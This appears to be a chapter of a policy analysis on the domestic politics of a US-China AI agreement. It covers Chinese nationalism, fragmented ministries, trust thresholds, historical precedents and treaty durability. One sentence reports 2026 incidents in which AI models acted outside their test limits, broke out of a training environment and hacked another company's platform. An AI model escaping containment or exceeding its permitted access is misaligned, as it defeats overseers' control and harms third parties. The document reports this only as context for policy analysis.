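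Online anger can serve some of the same purposes. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, argues that a wave of online nationalism helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, in 2012. Foreign observers noticed the anger and saw the government managing it, which reassured them that China would carry out its threats only if provoked. Many governments now monitor what Chinese internet users write about their countries, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, and Beijing tells them that popular nationalism limits its room to compromise.

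The Chinese government therefore creates part of the constraint that its negotiators describe. Before talks on an AI limit, Beijing could encourage anger about American chip controls and then say that the public would never accept a limit without access to better chips. It would be restricting its own freedom to compromise, as Schelling's negotiators do, and Washington would have to judge whether the anger was a real obstacle.

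Public hostility to a deal is a real constraint on China's leaders, not a bluff. Several past concessions provoked a backlash that the leadership had to take seriously. Schools and state media have spent decades teaching people about national humiliation, and censors cannot undo that in the weeks before a summit. Xi has more influence over public hostility to a deal than an American president has, but mostly before it builds up.

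### Many ministries and no clear lead on AI

Even if citizens stay quiet, a limit on AI would depend on officials who disagree about what AI is for. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes authority over AI in China as "fragmented by design." Several bodies can claim authority over AI, but none has both expertise in the risks of the most advanced models and the power to make the others comply. The last column below shows what a cap on training would probably require from each body.

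| Body | Main interest in AI | What a cap would probably need from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, algorithms and the registration of AI services | Refusing to register models above the cap |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industry and technical standards | An agreed way to measure computing power |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and data centres | Records of the largest data centres |
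| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research and innovation | Keeping state-funded projects within the cap |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime, network security and intelligence | Consent to any foreign inspection |
| People's Liberation Army | Military uses | Compliance, or an agreed exemption |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International talks | Negotiating the text |

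The foreign ministry is the most visible of these bodies abroad and one of the weakest on this subject. Asia Society says the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the others. One of its regional departments led the Chinese side at the 2024 Geneva dialogue. The commerce ministry, which handles export controls, has more direct influence, but higher-ranking bodies can overrule it. The military has its own groups that look for useful commercial technology and report through a separate channel. China's nearest counterpart to a government AI safety institute is a network of existing institutions, some of which test models, though the network itself does not.

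Responsibility for AI is also divided among the top leaders. Cai Qi is close to the cyberspace regulators. Three vice-premiers cover other areas: Ding Xuexiang oversees science policy, He Lifeng handles the economy and trade talks with the United States, and Zhang Guoqing is responsible for industry. According to Asia Society, Xi has balanced his colleagues' responsibilities instead of putting one of them in charge of all AI policy. This protects him from a rival with a power base in AI, but it means that only he can settle a serious disagreement.

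Officials could obstruct a limit without openly opposing China's leader. They might define computing power loosely, exempt favoured laboratories or delay the records that inspectors needed. These officials would therefore also have to ratify the limit, in Putnam's sense, and the dispute over Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that they do not always agree.

The American government is not obviously better organised than China's. Asia Society finds the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington, where the main centre for testing advanced models cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new head four days into the job. Bureaucratic division is therefore a reason to expect slow progress from both countries, not just China.

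Premise 4 is probably true of Xi, but the absence of elections only partly explains his freedom to accept an unpopular deal. Hu Jintao didn't face voters either, yet on Weeks's theory his colleagues were better able than Xi's to punish him for such a deal. Much of Xi's freedom comes from his personal control over careers and the security services, which a successor might not inherit. The argument contrasts a democracy with a one-party state, which leaves out this difference between leaders of the same state.

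China's leaders have the most freedom when an agreement looks equal, follows no explicit Chinese ultimatum and does not appear to result from American threats. Xi could accept an incident channel or a principle of human control on those terms with little risk, and the evidence of 2026 suggests that Trump could too. The difference between them should matter most for a training cap. Xi would not need 67 senators to approve one, but he would have to want it enough to make the ministries, the security services and the army carry it out.

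## What happens when elites and citizens stop trusting the other country

Premise 5 is that a one-party leadership has less freedom to concede when its country's elites and citizens stop trusting the rival. Xi can accept an AI limit that some officials dislike, because their careers depend on him. But if they expect the United States to break the agreement, overruling them does not make the United States any more likely to keep it.

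### Disliking a deal and expecting the rival to cheat

Suppose Xi is considering a cap on AI training. A minister who dislikes the cap because it slows a favoured company will probably obey. But if a minister warns that American laboratories will secretly exceed the cap, so that China falls behind and gets nothing in return, Xi has reason to listen even if nobody can punish him. If he signs anyway and the minister is right, rivals in the party can call the cap a betrayal.

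A simple formula separates the two problems. Let *p* be the chance that the rival complies, *B* the gain if it does, *L* the loss if it cheats, and *D* the political damage the leader suffers at home for signing. Signing makes sense only if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *D*, which means that *p* must be above

(L + D) / (B + L)

The table uses invented values. *B* is 10 throughout, and *D* is 1 for the Chinese leader and 4 for the American president.

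| Agreement | Loss if the rival cheats | Trust the Chinese leader needs | Trust the American president needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap with weak inspections | 20 | 70% | 80% |
| The same cap with inspections that catch cheating early | 5 | 40% | 60% |

With weak inspections, a leader who puts the chance of compliance at 60 per cent should refuse, even if signing would do no political damage. A leader free from voters would decide differently from an elected one only when trust is between 70 and 80 per cent. Better inspections widen that range to between 40 and 60 per cent, because the leader has less to lose from misplaced trust. Distrust can therefore narrow the gap between the two systems, especially when cheating would be very harmful. But the president's political penalty might also be larger for a training cap than for a modest agreement, which would push the two thresholds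 apart again.

Distrust can increase *D* as well as lower *p*. If suspicion of the United States made it easier to accuse Xi of betrayal and so raised *D* from 1 to 3, he would need about 77 per cent trust to accept the weakly inspected cap.

### Distrust of a country, an election or a leader

One reason people may distrust another country's promises is that they believe it wants the agreement only to gain an advantage. Inspections can reduce this worry if they make cheating hard to hide, but they don't help if the terms favour the rival even when both sides comply.

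Elites and citizens may believe that the rival's leader is sincere but doubt that the promise will survive the next election. Chinese officials can have this doubt about any American president, and several presidents have abandoned their predecessors' agreements. Inspections would not help, because they detect hidden violations and an American withdrawal would be public. China could protect itself by asking for its benefits early or by giving up only what it could quickly take back. A successor to Xi could also reverse his policy, but Americans cannot know when that might happen.

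Trust can also depend on one person. Ng reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Xi had met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Such trust may help the two men reach an agreement, but Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a Chinese official could trust him and still doubt that the next president would keep the agreement.

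AI adds another reason to doubt either government's promises, because a government may sincerely promise to restrain AI systems and still fail to control them. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists incidents from the summer of 2026 in which models acted outside the limits of their tests. OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked another company's platform. The incidents also involved a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot.

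### Zhu Rongji's trade concessions, 1999

In April 1999 China's premier, Zhu Rongji, went to Washington hoping to settle the terms on which China would join the World Trade Organization. He offered to cut tariffs sharply and to open banking, insurance and telecommunications further to foreign firms. President Clinton declined to close the deal after advisers warned him about opposition in Congress. American trade officials then published a list of Zhu's concessions without Beijing's consent.

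Zhu went home without an agreement after revealing what he would give up. Ministries that protected the affected industries objected, and some critics called him a traitor. They compared the published terms to the Twenty-One Demands, with which Japan had tried to dominate China in 1915, according to the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith. Then, on 7 May, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it a mistake, but many Chinese did not believe this, and Beijing suspended the trade talks.

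Jiang Zemin, the party leader, agreed to resume the talks when he met Clinton in Auckland in September. The two governments signed an agreement on 15 November 1999, on terms close to those of April. China joined the WTO on 11 December 2001, and Zhu remained premier until his term ended in March 2003.

Zhu's critics were already attacking him in April, but over the size of the concessions, the threat to protected industries and the embarrassment of a public refusal rather than distrust of the United States. The bombing made distrust of American intentions a much more serious obstacle, which helps explain why the talks stopped for four months. The agreement survived because Jiang and Zhu still wanted WTO membership and had enough authority to return to the negotiations.

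American politics caused part of the damage to Zhu. Clinton refused Zhu's offer because he feared Congress, and though he later tried to recover it, the refusal had exposed Zhu to his critics. A Chinese leader who made a bold offer on AI would run the same risk if an American president encouraged it and then found that the Senate would not agree.

### The East China Sea gas understanding, 2008

China and Japan both claim rights to gas beneath the East China Sea. Japan says the boundary should follow a line midway between their coasts, and China says its rights extend much further towards Japan. On 18 June 2008, a month after Hu Jintao visited Tokyo, the two governments announced an understanding that set this dispute aside. They would jointly develop about 2,700 square kilometres straddling the midway line. Japanese companies could also invest, under Chinese law, in Chunxiao, a gas field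 that China had already developed on its side of the line.

Many Chinese internet users called the understanding a sell-out. Chinese officials responded by stressing that Chunxiao belonged to China and that Japanese investment there was not joint development. The understanding needed a treaty to take effect, but formal talks on one did not begin until July 2010. That September, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard vessels near the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu. Japan detained the captain, and China postponed the next round of talks. The two countries never concluded the treaty, and in 2015 Japan published photographs of 16 Chinese gas platforms near the midway line.

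Chinese critics at first objected to the terms. They thought the joint area gave weight to Japan's boundary claim and gave Japan a share of gas that was already China's. Neither complaint depended on expecting Japan to cheat. But memories of Japan's wartime invasion made any concession to Tokyo more offensive, and after the collision, distrust of Japanese intentions gave Beijing a reason to stop talking. Japan had also changed prime minister three times since the announcement, so China was no longer dealing with the leader who had agreed to the deal.

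This case fits poorly with premise 4. Hu faced no voters, yet within days his government retreated from the understanding it had reached by describing it as narrowly as it could. He shared power with colleagues, and neither they nor the state oil company that ran Chunxiao had much to gain from defending the deal. Xi has more authority to enforce such an understanding, but he would also have to protect his reputation for firmness over maritime claims.

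### The backlash against Gorbachev, 1987–1991

Mikhail Gorbachev made larger concessions than Zhu or Hu. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet officers particularly resented the loss of the Oka, a new missile which they said had a range below the treaty's lower limit. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops, asking for nothing in return. In 1990 he accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

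The Soviet armed forces did not openly defy Gorbachev over arms control, but they undermined one agreement. A treaty signed in November 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other conventional weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Before the signing, the Soviet military moved thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. Afterwards it claimed that several army units belonged to the navy and were therefore exempt. The United States and its allies rejected this claim, and the dispute lasted until June 1991. By evading a deal they thought dangerous, Soviet officers gave the other side good reason to distrust their country.

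Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, resigned in December 1990 after months of attacks from hardliners and warned that a dictatorship was coming. In June 1991 the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told a closed session of the legislature that Western intelligence had been recruiting agents of influence inside the Soviet Union, implying that people around Gorbachev were serving the enemy. As evidence he read out a secret KGB report from 1977.

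On 18 August 1991 Kryuchkov, the defence minister and other senior officials had Gorbachev confined to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they announced a state of emergency. Their coup had collapsed by 21 August. Gorbachev returned to Moscow with little authority and resigned as president on 25 December, as the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

The plotters could use distrust of the United States to portray Gorbachev as a traitor, but other fears probably mattered more to them. They announced the emergency the day before several republics were due to sign a treaty giving them much of the central government's power. The plotters' appeal to the public focused on the breakup of the country and the failing economy. They also told foreign governments that the Soviet Union would keep its existing treaties, a promise they would have been unlikely to make if distrust of the United States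 had been their main motive.

These three episodes only partly support premise 5. In each, critics first attacked what the leader had given away or what was happening at home. Distrust of the rival either strengthened the critics later or was the basis for accusing the leader of betrayal. All three episodes are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often leaders concede to a distrusted rival without trouble.

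### Accusations of broken promises

Experiments can isolate the effect of distrust better than these histories can. *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger, 2022) reports a November 2020 survey of 4,181 people in the United States and China. Respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with an ally, an adversary, an unnamed country or the other country in the survey. Some read that the partner had a history of keeping its trade promises, some read that it had a history of breaking them, and the rest read nothing about its record. In every version, the partner had pledged to honour the new agreement.

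Respondents rated the agreement from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). Americans' average support for a deal with China was about 1.1 when they knew nothing of its record and about −0.1 when they read that it had broken promises. A record of broken promises lowered support for deals with allies by a similar amount. In both countries, a bad record reduced support more than a good record increased it.

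Schweinberger also asked respondents how trustworthy the partner seemed. Differences in their answers accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap between the good and bad records among Americans, and about 40 per cent among Chinese respondents. These shares are less certain than the main result, because respondents judged the agreement first and may then have adjusted their view of the partner to match.

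A second experiment asked Americans and Chinese to choose between pairs of trade agreements whose partners had different records on several subjects. Americans chose a partner that kept its trade promises about 58 per cent of the time and one that broke them about 44 per cent. Chinese respondents chose them 63 and 38 per cent of the time, a larger difference. Broken promises on military affairs and human rights also lowered support in both countries, although the agreements were only about trade.

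An AI agreement could therefore lose support because of an unrelated dispute. If China fails to buy the aircraft and farm goods it promised in May 2026 to buy, American opponents could cite that failure to argue against a training cap. If Washington breaks a promise on tariffs, Chinese opponents could do the same. A government could not easily repair the damage by keeping small promises, such as answering calls on the AI incident channel, because good behaviour raised trust less than bad behaviour lowered it.

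The results do not support the idea that citizens of a one-party state do not care whether a rival keeps its word. But the Chinese respondents were judging a proposal their leaders had not yet endorsed, and they might have answered more favourably if state media had already declared the partner reliable.

### Chinese reactions to American trade barriers

*Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three online experiments conducted between 2019 and 2021, each with about 3,000 Chinese respondents. Steinberg and Tan reminded some respondents that the United States had raised trade barriers, then asked all of them what China should do with its own barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot).

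| Survey | What was happening | Favoured higher barriers, no reminder | Favoured higher barriers, after the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Trade talks seemed to be going well | 13% | 26% |
| July–August 2019 | Washington had just raised tariffs and restricted Huawei | 53% | 68% |
| April–May 2021 | President Biden had kept the tariffs | 52% | 70% |

The real escalation of May 2019 seems to have changed opinion more than any reminder did. Among people who got no reminder, average support for open trade was about two points lower in the second survey than in the first. Differences in age, income and education between the two groups of respondents did not explain the fall, but the researchers could not rule out unmeasured differences.

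The first two surveys also included experiments in which respondents who read about American restrictions on high-technology products were much less likely to favour cooperating with foreign firms on technology. This is the closest evidence on how Chinese citizens react to chip controls, and it suggests that the controls reduce support for working with foreign companies in general, not just American ones.

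In the trade experiments, too, people turned against open trade in general. Steinberg and Tan estimated that a wish to retaliate against the United States explained only about 9 per cent of the fall in support. The true share may be higher, since support for trade with the United States was already very low and had little room to fall. If Chinese opinion on AI works the same way, American pressure could reduce support for international limits even when a neutral body proposes them.

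State propaganda does not seem to explain these reactions. The effect was similar in periods when the party's main newspaper covered trade very differently. In most versions, people who followed the news more closely did not react more strongly. A similar reminder also lowered support for freer trade in Argentina, a democracy, by 7.6 percentage points.

The surveys did not measure trust, however. Respondents may have wanted to retaliate against American tariffs, or decided that free trade was no longer the normal rule, without expecting the United States to break a future promise. In the second survey, people who also read that retaliation would break WTO rules were 0.4 points more supportive of open trade than those who read only about American tariffs. This result is more hopeful for an agreement, because it suggests that an existing commitment can reduce some of the anger.

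### Chinese suspicions about arms control and chips

According to McGuire, some leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army distrust arms control itself. They have described it as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions in arms talks with the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. On this view, an agreement could harm China even if the United States kept every promise, because the terms would preserve the American lead.

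The 1991 coup only weakly supports this history, because the Soviet economy and the rebellious republics endangered the state much more than the missile treaties did. Xi also explained the Soviet collapse differently. In a December 2012 speech to officials, which later leaked, he blamed it on a loss of ideological conviction and of party control over the army. That view is compatible with arms control, but it would make him wary of any agreement that his generals regarded as surrender.

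American chip controls make these suspicions easier to believe. Washington began blocking China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines in 2019 and banned sales of leading AI chips in October 2022. In July 2026, Global Times, a party newspaper, described the American strategy as an attempt to prolong a window of advantage as long as possible (Asia Times, 2026). *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another way to contain China.

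In September Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should keep its chip restrictions and slow China's progress. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering," according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

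Other Chinese commentators doubted the White House's motives for holding talks. Asia Times quotes Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, who thought Trump was being friendly because of the midterm elections and would go back to containing China afterward. This was only half right, since Washington tightened its chip rules after the vote but Trump also met Xi again that week.

Some of this suspicion comes from people outside government and is directed at American companies. In a blog post that spread widely in September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his complaint that he had to keep working in a race he disliked because other companies would continue without him. A treaty between governments might not reassure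 someone like Liu, who fears that a few American companies will control the technology.

Some Chinese scepticism about AI limits has little to do with distrust of the United States. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that many Chinese people see warnings of an AI catastrophe as remote and distinctly Western. Someone who thinks the state could switch off a dangerous system has less reason to accept a limit, even if they trust the Americans.

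The official tone also changed quickly. Within days of the attack on Amodei's essay, Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) argued that no country could deal with AI's risks alone. After the Washington summit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes," as *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reports. Either the attack or the calls for cooperation may be sincere, but the contrast between them makes state media a poor guide to how much Chinese leaders distrust the United States.

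### American doubts about China

American critics suspect Beijing of using safety talks to catch up. McGuire argues that China wants an AI dialogue mainly to gain access to American technology, that it has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, and that nobody could verify an agreement limiting AI. He gives no example of a broken commitment. China has joined several arms treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, though none required it to limit its own nuclear forces.

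McGuire also thinks China lacks an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, which persuaded American and Soviet leaders that they needed agreements. The two countries signed an agreement to set up a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of that crisis. If he is right, Chinese leaders might not fear an AI disaster enough to accept limits, even if they trusted the United States.

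The administration has voiced similar suspicions while negotiating. Bessent said in July that officials were finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones. AsiaOne reports that, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Each country's critics can find support for their suspicions in what the other's commentators write. Chen said China's real concerns were access to technology and looser export controls, which is close to what McGuire suspects. McGuire wants to use the controls to widen the American lead to as much as two years, which is close to what Global Times suspects. These are individuals' views, but a negotiator in either capital could quote them as proof that the other side was not mainly interested in safety.

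Unlike McGuire, Brundage and Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that Washington should reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine Communist Party rule. If Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to their survival, they might cut corners on safety or move against Taiwan. McGuire expects China to comply with an agreement if it fears detection by a much stronger rival, whereas Brundage and Werner expect it to take more precautions if it feels less threatened. The trade experiments favour reassurance because they suggest that pressure hardens Chinese opinion, but they cannot show how Xi himself would respond.

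### Whether distrust narrows the gap

Distrust probably makes Xi's position on a training cap more like an American president's. Xi could silence officials who disliked the cap, but he would still have to judge whether American laboratories would obey it and whether whoever won the next American election would keep it. If he doubts the president's promise, he will offer less in return, and the president will have a worse deal to defend in Washington.

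Premise 5 may therefore overstate the importance of distrust among elites and citizens as a group. It fits Hu, whose colleagues could make it hard to carry out a concession to a distrusted neighbour. Xi has removed many of the people who could organise against him, so his own distrust may matter more than that of other elites or citizens. If he believed the United States would keep its word, he could probably impose an agreement on sceptical officials, although they might obstruct it as the Soviet military did in 1990. His control over the party would not make him more willing to sign if he expected the United States to break the agreement.

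Small agreements need much less trust. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, despite the suspicion, the two governments agreed on the AI incident channel at the September summit and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Neither country would lose much if the other failed to use the channel.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that even a more demanding safety pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In the formula, these measures would lower *L*, the loss from being cheated, but only if they let each side detect a violation early enough to respond, which is harder for AI training than for missiles in silos. They also would not ease the Chinese strategists' suspicion, because it is about who gains when everyone complies.

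## Whether an AI agreement would outlast the leaders who made it

On this argument, the AI agreements that Washington does accept may not last once the leaders who made them have gone. Trump must leave office in January 2029, while Xi has no fixed date for leaving. Even so, most research on older agreements suggests that China's promise would fail before America's. But the United States has also withdrawn from several prominent agreements since 2001.

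### How doubts about the next election can stop a deal

A government may refuse to sign an agreement with one president if it expects the next to cancel it. In an invented example, China gives up 10 units of benefit at once by shutting some data centres under an AI agreement, and gains 6 units in each of three American presidential terms for as long as the agreement survives. The first 6 is certain. If the agreement has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each election, the expected gain is 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 10.5, so China should sign. At 40 per cent, the expected gain is 6 + 2.4 + 0.96 = 9.36, so China should refuse. China breaks even at about 46 per cent.

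China could ask to pay in stages instead, with 5 at the start and 2.5 in each later term that the agreement survived. At 40 per cent, its expected cost would be 5 + 1 + 0.4 = 6.4, and the deal would again be worth making. But paying in stages would also make it easier for China to leave. If the benefit fell from 6 to 2 after the first election, China would leave rather than keep paying 2.5 a term, whereas if it had paid everything in advance it would stay, because leaving would save it nothing.

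### Evidence that democracies keep their commitments

The nineteenth-century French writer Alexis de Tocqueville feared that democracies would handle foreign policy badly because their leaders and public opinion changed so often. The political scientist Ashley Leeds recalls this fear in Rice University's *New Rice book* and argues that a century of data does not support it.

Some of the early evidence concerned military alliances. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between two democracies lasted longer than others. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the last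 one, while such a change made no difference in democracies.

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the test to alliances, votes in the United Nations General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. The data covered every country with more than half a million people from 1919 to 2018. Michaela Mattes described the results in a 2023 interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*. Democracies were at least as consistent as other states on alliances, votes and sanctions, and often more so. On trade, democracies also tended to change course when a leader with different supporters took over.

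Mattes gave two reasons for the consistency. First, an American president needs about half the vote, so many of the people who elect one president also matter to the next. A military ruler may depend on only a few officers, and his successor may depend on entirely different ones. Second, democratic leaders who want a change must get it past legislatures, courts and officials. Trump often attacked NATO in his first term, for example, but the United States stayed in, partly because Congress voted overwhelmingly to support the alliance.

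On this reasoning, an AI agreement that Trump signed would have a fair chance of lasting beyond 2029. A Republican successor would want many of the same voters, and a Democratic one would depend on people who are more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast. Neither would have an obvious reason to cancel a limit on training, although a Democrat might try to take back any chips Trump had offered in exchange for it.

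How an agreement ends also matters. Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, traced 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989.

| What happened to the alliance | Number |
|---|---|
| A member violated or renounced it | 105 |
| The members replaced it with different obligations | 75 |
| It reached its planned end | 47 |
| A member lost its independence | 33 |
| It was still running in 2001, or the members renewed the same obligations | 44 |

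Alliances that reached their planned end had the shortest average life, so a short agreement can be reliable. Democracies were less likely to break their alliances. The published version of the study, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), adds that governments were less likely to break an alliance that included cooperation on other subjects.

Leeds and Savun found that alliances were more likely to end early when a member's power or political system had changed since the signing. A change in relative power is the obvious danger for an AI agreement. A limit on training that suits the United States and China while the United States is some months ahead might not suit Washington if China caught up, or Beijing if the American lead doubled.

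### How far the evidence applies to China

Most of this research concerns allies, who usually want the same things, whereas the United States and China are rivals and only one of them is a democracy. Gaubatz found that alliances between two democracies outlasted both mixed alliances and those between two non-democracies. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, used a database of friendly and hostile acts between states and found that a democracy and an autocracy cooperated less readily than two governments of the same kind.

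Democracies may also keep their promises more often because they make smaller ones. Among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to commit members to consult in a future crisis rather than to fight. The AI dialogue and incident channel are small promises of this kind, and a training cap would be a much larger one.

In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch challenged the favourable view of democracies. They examined whether states intervened on behalf of their allies, rather than how long alliances lasted. In their account, regular changes of government and well-organised interest groups can lead a democracy to depart from its informal promises, so democracies gain most from putting a commitment in a formal agreement. If they are right, what Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI so far is vulnerable,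 because all of it is informal.

### Four American withdrawals

The United States has left two arms control treaties, a nuclear deal and a climate agreement since 2001.

| Agreement | Approval in the United States | Exit | Time in effect | Main reason the president gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Senate, 88–2 | George W. Bush, June 2002 | Almost 30 years | The need for defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states |
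| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Senate, 93–5 | Trump, August 2019 | 31 years | Russian cheating |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | President Obama, after a review by Congress | Trump, May 2018 | Under 3 years | Terms too weak and too short |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | President Obama alone | Trump, November 2020 | 4 years | Cost to the American economy |

Republican presidents made all four decisions without a vote in Congress. But only two of the four look like the predicted problem, in which a new president cancels a predecessor's unpopular deal.

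The INF Treaty survived five changes of US president before Trump withdrew from it. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and Trump's administration repeated the charge, so the complaint did not depend on which party held office. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty ten years after the Soviet Union, the other original signatory, dissolved. Putin called the decision a mistake but signed the SORT arms treaty with Bush five months after the announcement.

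The Iran and Paris exits fit the prediction much better. Trump had campaigned against both agreements, and no new violation or crisis forced either exit. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the nuclear limits when he left the Iran deal. American policy on the Paris Agreement then reversed twice more, with President Biden rejoining in February 2021 and Trump taking the country out again in January 2026.

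The Iran nuclear deal is probably the best available comparison for an AI deal with China, because it involved a rival that many in Congress distrusted and never went to the Senate as a treaty. No Republican senator supported it. In March 2015, during the talks, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen." In terms of the invented example, they were telling Iran to lower its estimate of the chance that the deal would survive an election. Iran accepted the deal anyway and received sanctions relief in January 2016, but it lost the American part of that relief after Trump withdrew from the deal. In 2019, Iran began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits.

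The two agreements with Senate approval lasted about ten times as long as the Iran deal. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and all four come from a list of agreements that ended. But Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which draws on wider evidence, also found that American treaties had lasted longer than executive agreements. It attributed the difference to the political sacrifices needed to get the Senate's consent. A president who makes those sacrifices shows other governments that the commitment is serious.

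Koremenos (2019) explains in a reply that Nyarko measured durability by whether an agreement stayed in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's official list. An agreement can stay on the list long after governments have stopped taking it seriously. Presidents may also choose the treaty form for agreements that already have broad support, and that support, rather than the treaty form, would then explain some of the reason treaties last longer.

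Senate approval of a treaty does not give the Senate control over withdrawal from it. In 1979, when President Carter established relations with Beijing, he ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan on his own authority. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had the power. In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. The Senate could attach the same condition to its approval of an AI treaty, though a president might challenge it in court.

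### What polarisation changes

The consistency found in democracies depends on successive leaders needing some of the same voters. Mattes worries that polarisation weakens this incentive, because a president whose supporters have little in common with the other party's supporters has less reason to keep moderate policies. She thinks the danger is even greater when parties want to undo whatever their opponents did, even if their own supporters gain nothing. If leaders also weaken legislatures and courts, fewer people can stop a reversal.

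Her data end in 2018 and include neither arms control nor climate agreements, so they leave out most of the decisions that have made other governments nervous about the United States. In the Rice article, Leeds suggests that Trump's policy changes may prove to be exceptions, but agrees that the pattern might not hold in future. Foreigners do seem to notice American divisions. In an experiment in Britain, the political scientist Rachel Myrick found that reminding people of polarisation in the United States worsened their view of relations between the two countries.

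AI policy is so far less polarised than climate policy in the United States. Most Republicans and most Democrats think AI is developing too fast, and many Americans trust neither party on the subject. An agreement that one party signed over the other's objections could change this. If AI limits became known as one party's achievement, as the Paris Agreement did, the next president from the other party might cancel them for that reason alone.

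### What can end an autocracy's commitment

Leeds and colleagues found that a non-democracy's alliances are most at risk when a new leader depends on different supporters than the last one did. A revolution is the most extreme case. The Bolsheviks renounced all of Russia's alliances when they took power in 1917. Leeds and Savun note that a change of system does not always have this effect. In 1991, for example, the Russian government promised to keep the Soviet Union's agreements.

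Xi is 73 and has not named a successor. He could stay in power through several American elections, which would make China's policy more predictable. But nobody outside the leadership can say when he will leave or who will benefit. A successor who owed his position to the army might drop limits Xi had imposed on military AI.

An autocrat can also change his mind while in office, and fewer people can stop him. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by hacking. Security companies reported less Chinese hacking of American firms around that time, although the decline had begun before the agreement. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. Xi was still in power, but Obama's successor had started a trade war, so both countries had changed their behaviour by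 then.

China sometimes leaves an agreement formally in place after it has stopped valuing it. Its 1950 treaty with the Soviet Union committed the two countries to defend each other for 30 years. By 1969 their troops were fighting on the border, yet Beijing waited until 1979 to announce that it would not renew the treaty. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the 1984 declaration with Britain on Hong Kong's future a historical document without practical significance, though Britain regards it as a treaty in force. An AI agreement could fail in the same way, with both governments still expressing support for it while Chinese laboratories ignored its limits.

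### Whether anyone would punish a broken promise to China

Leaders sometimes keep promises because breaking them would anger people at home or abroad. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this would protect a promise about very powerful AI. They consider a future in which the United States gets such AI first and could use it to overpower its rivals. Rivals who expected this might attack before it happened. The United States could try to reassure them by promising never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, but the promise would have to be believable.

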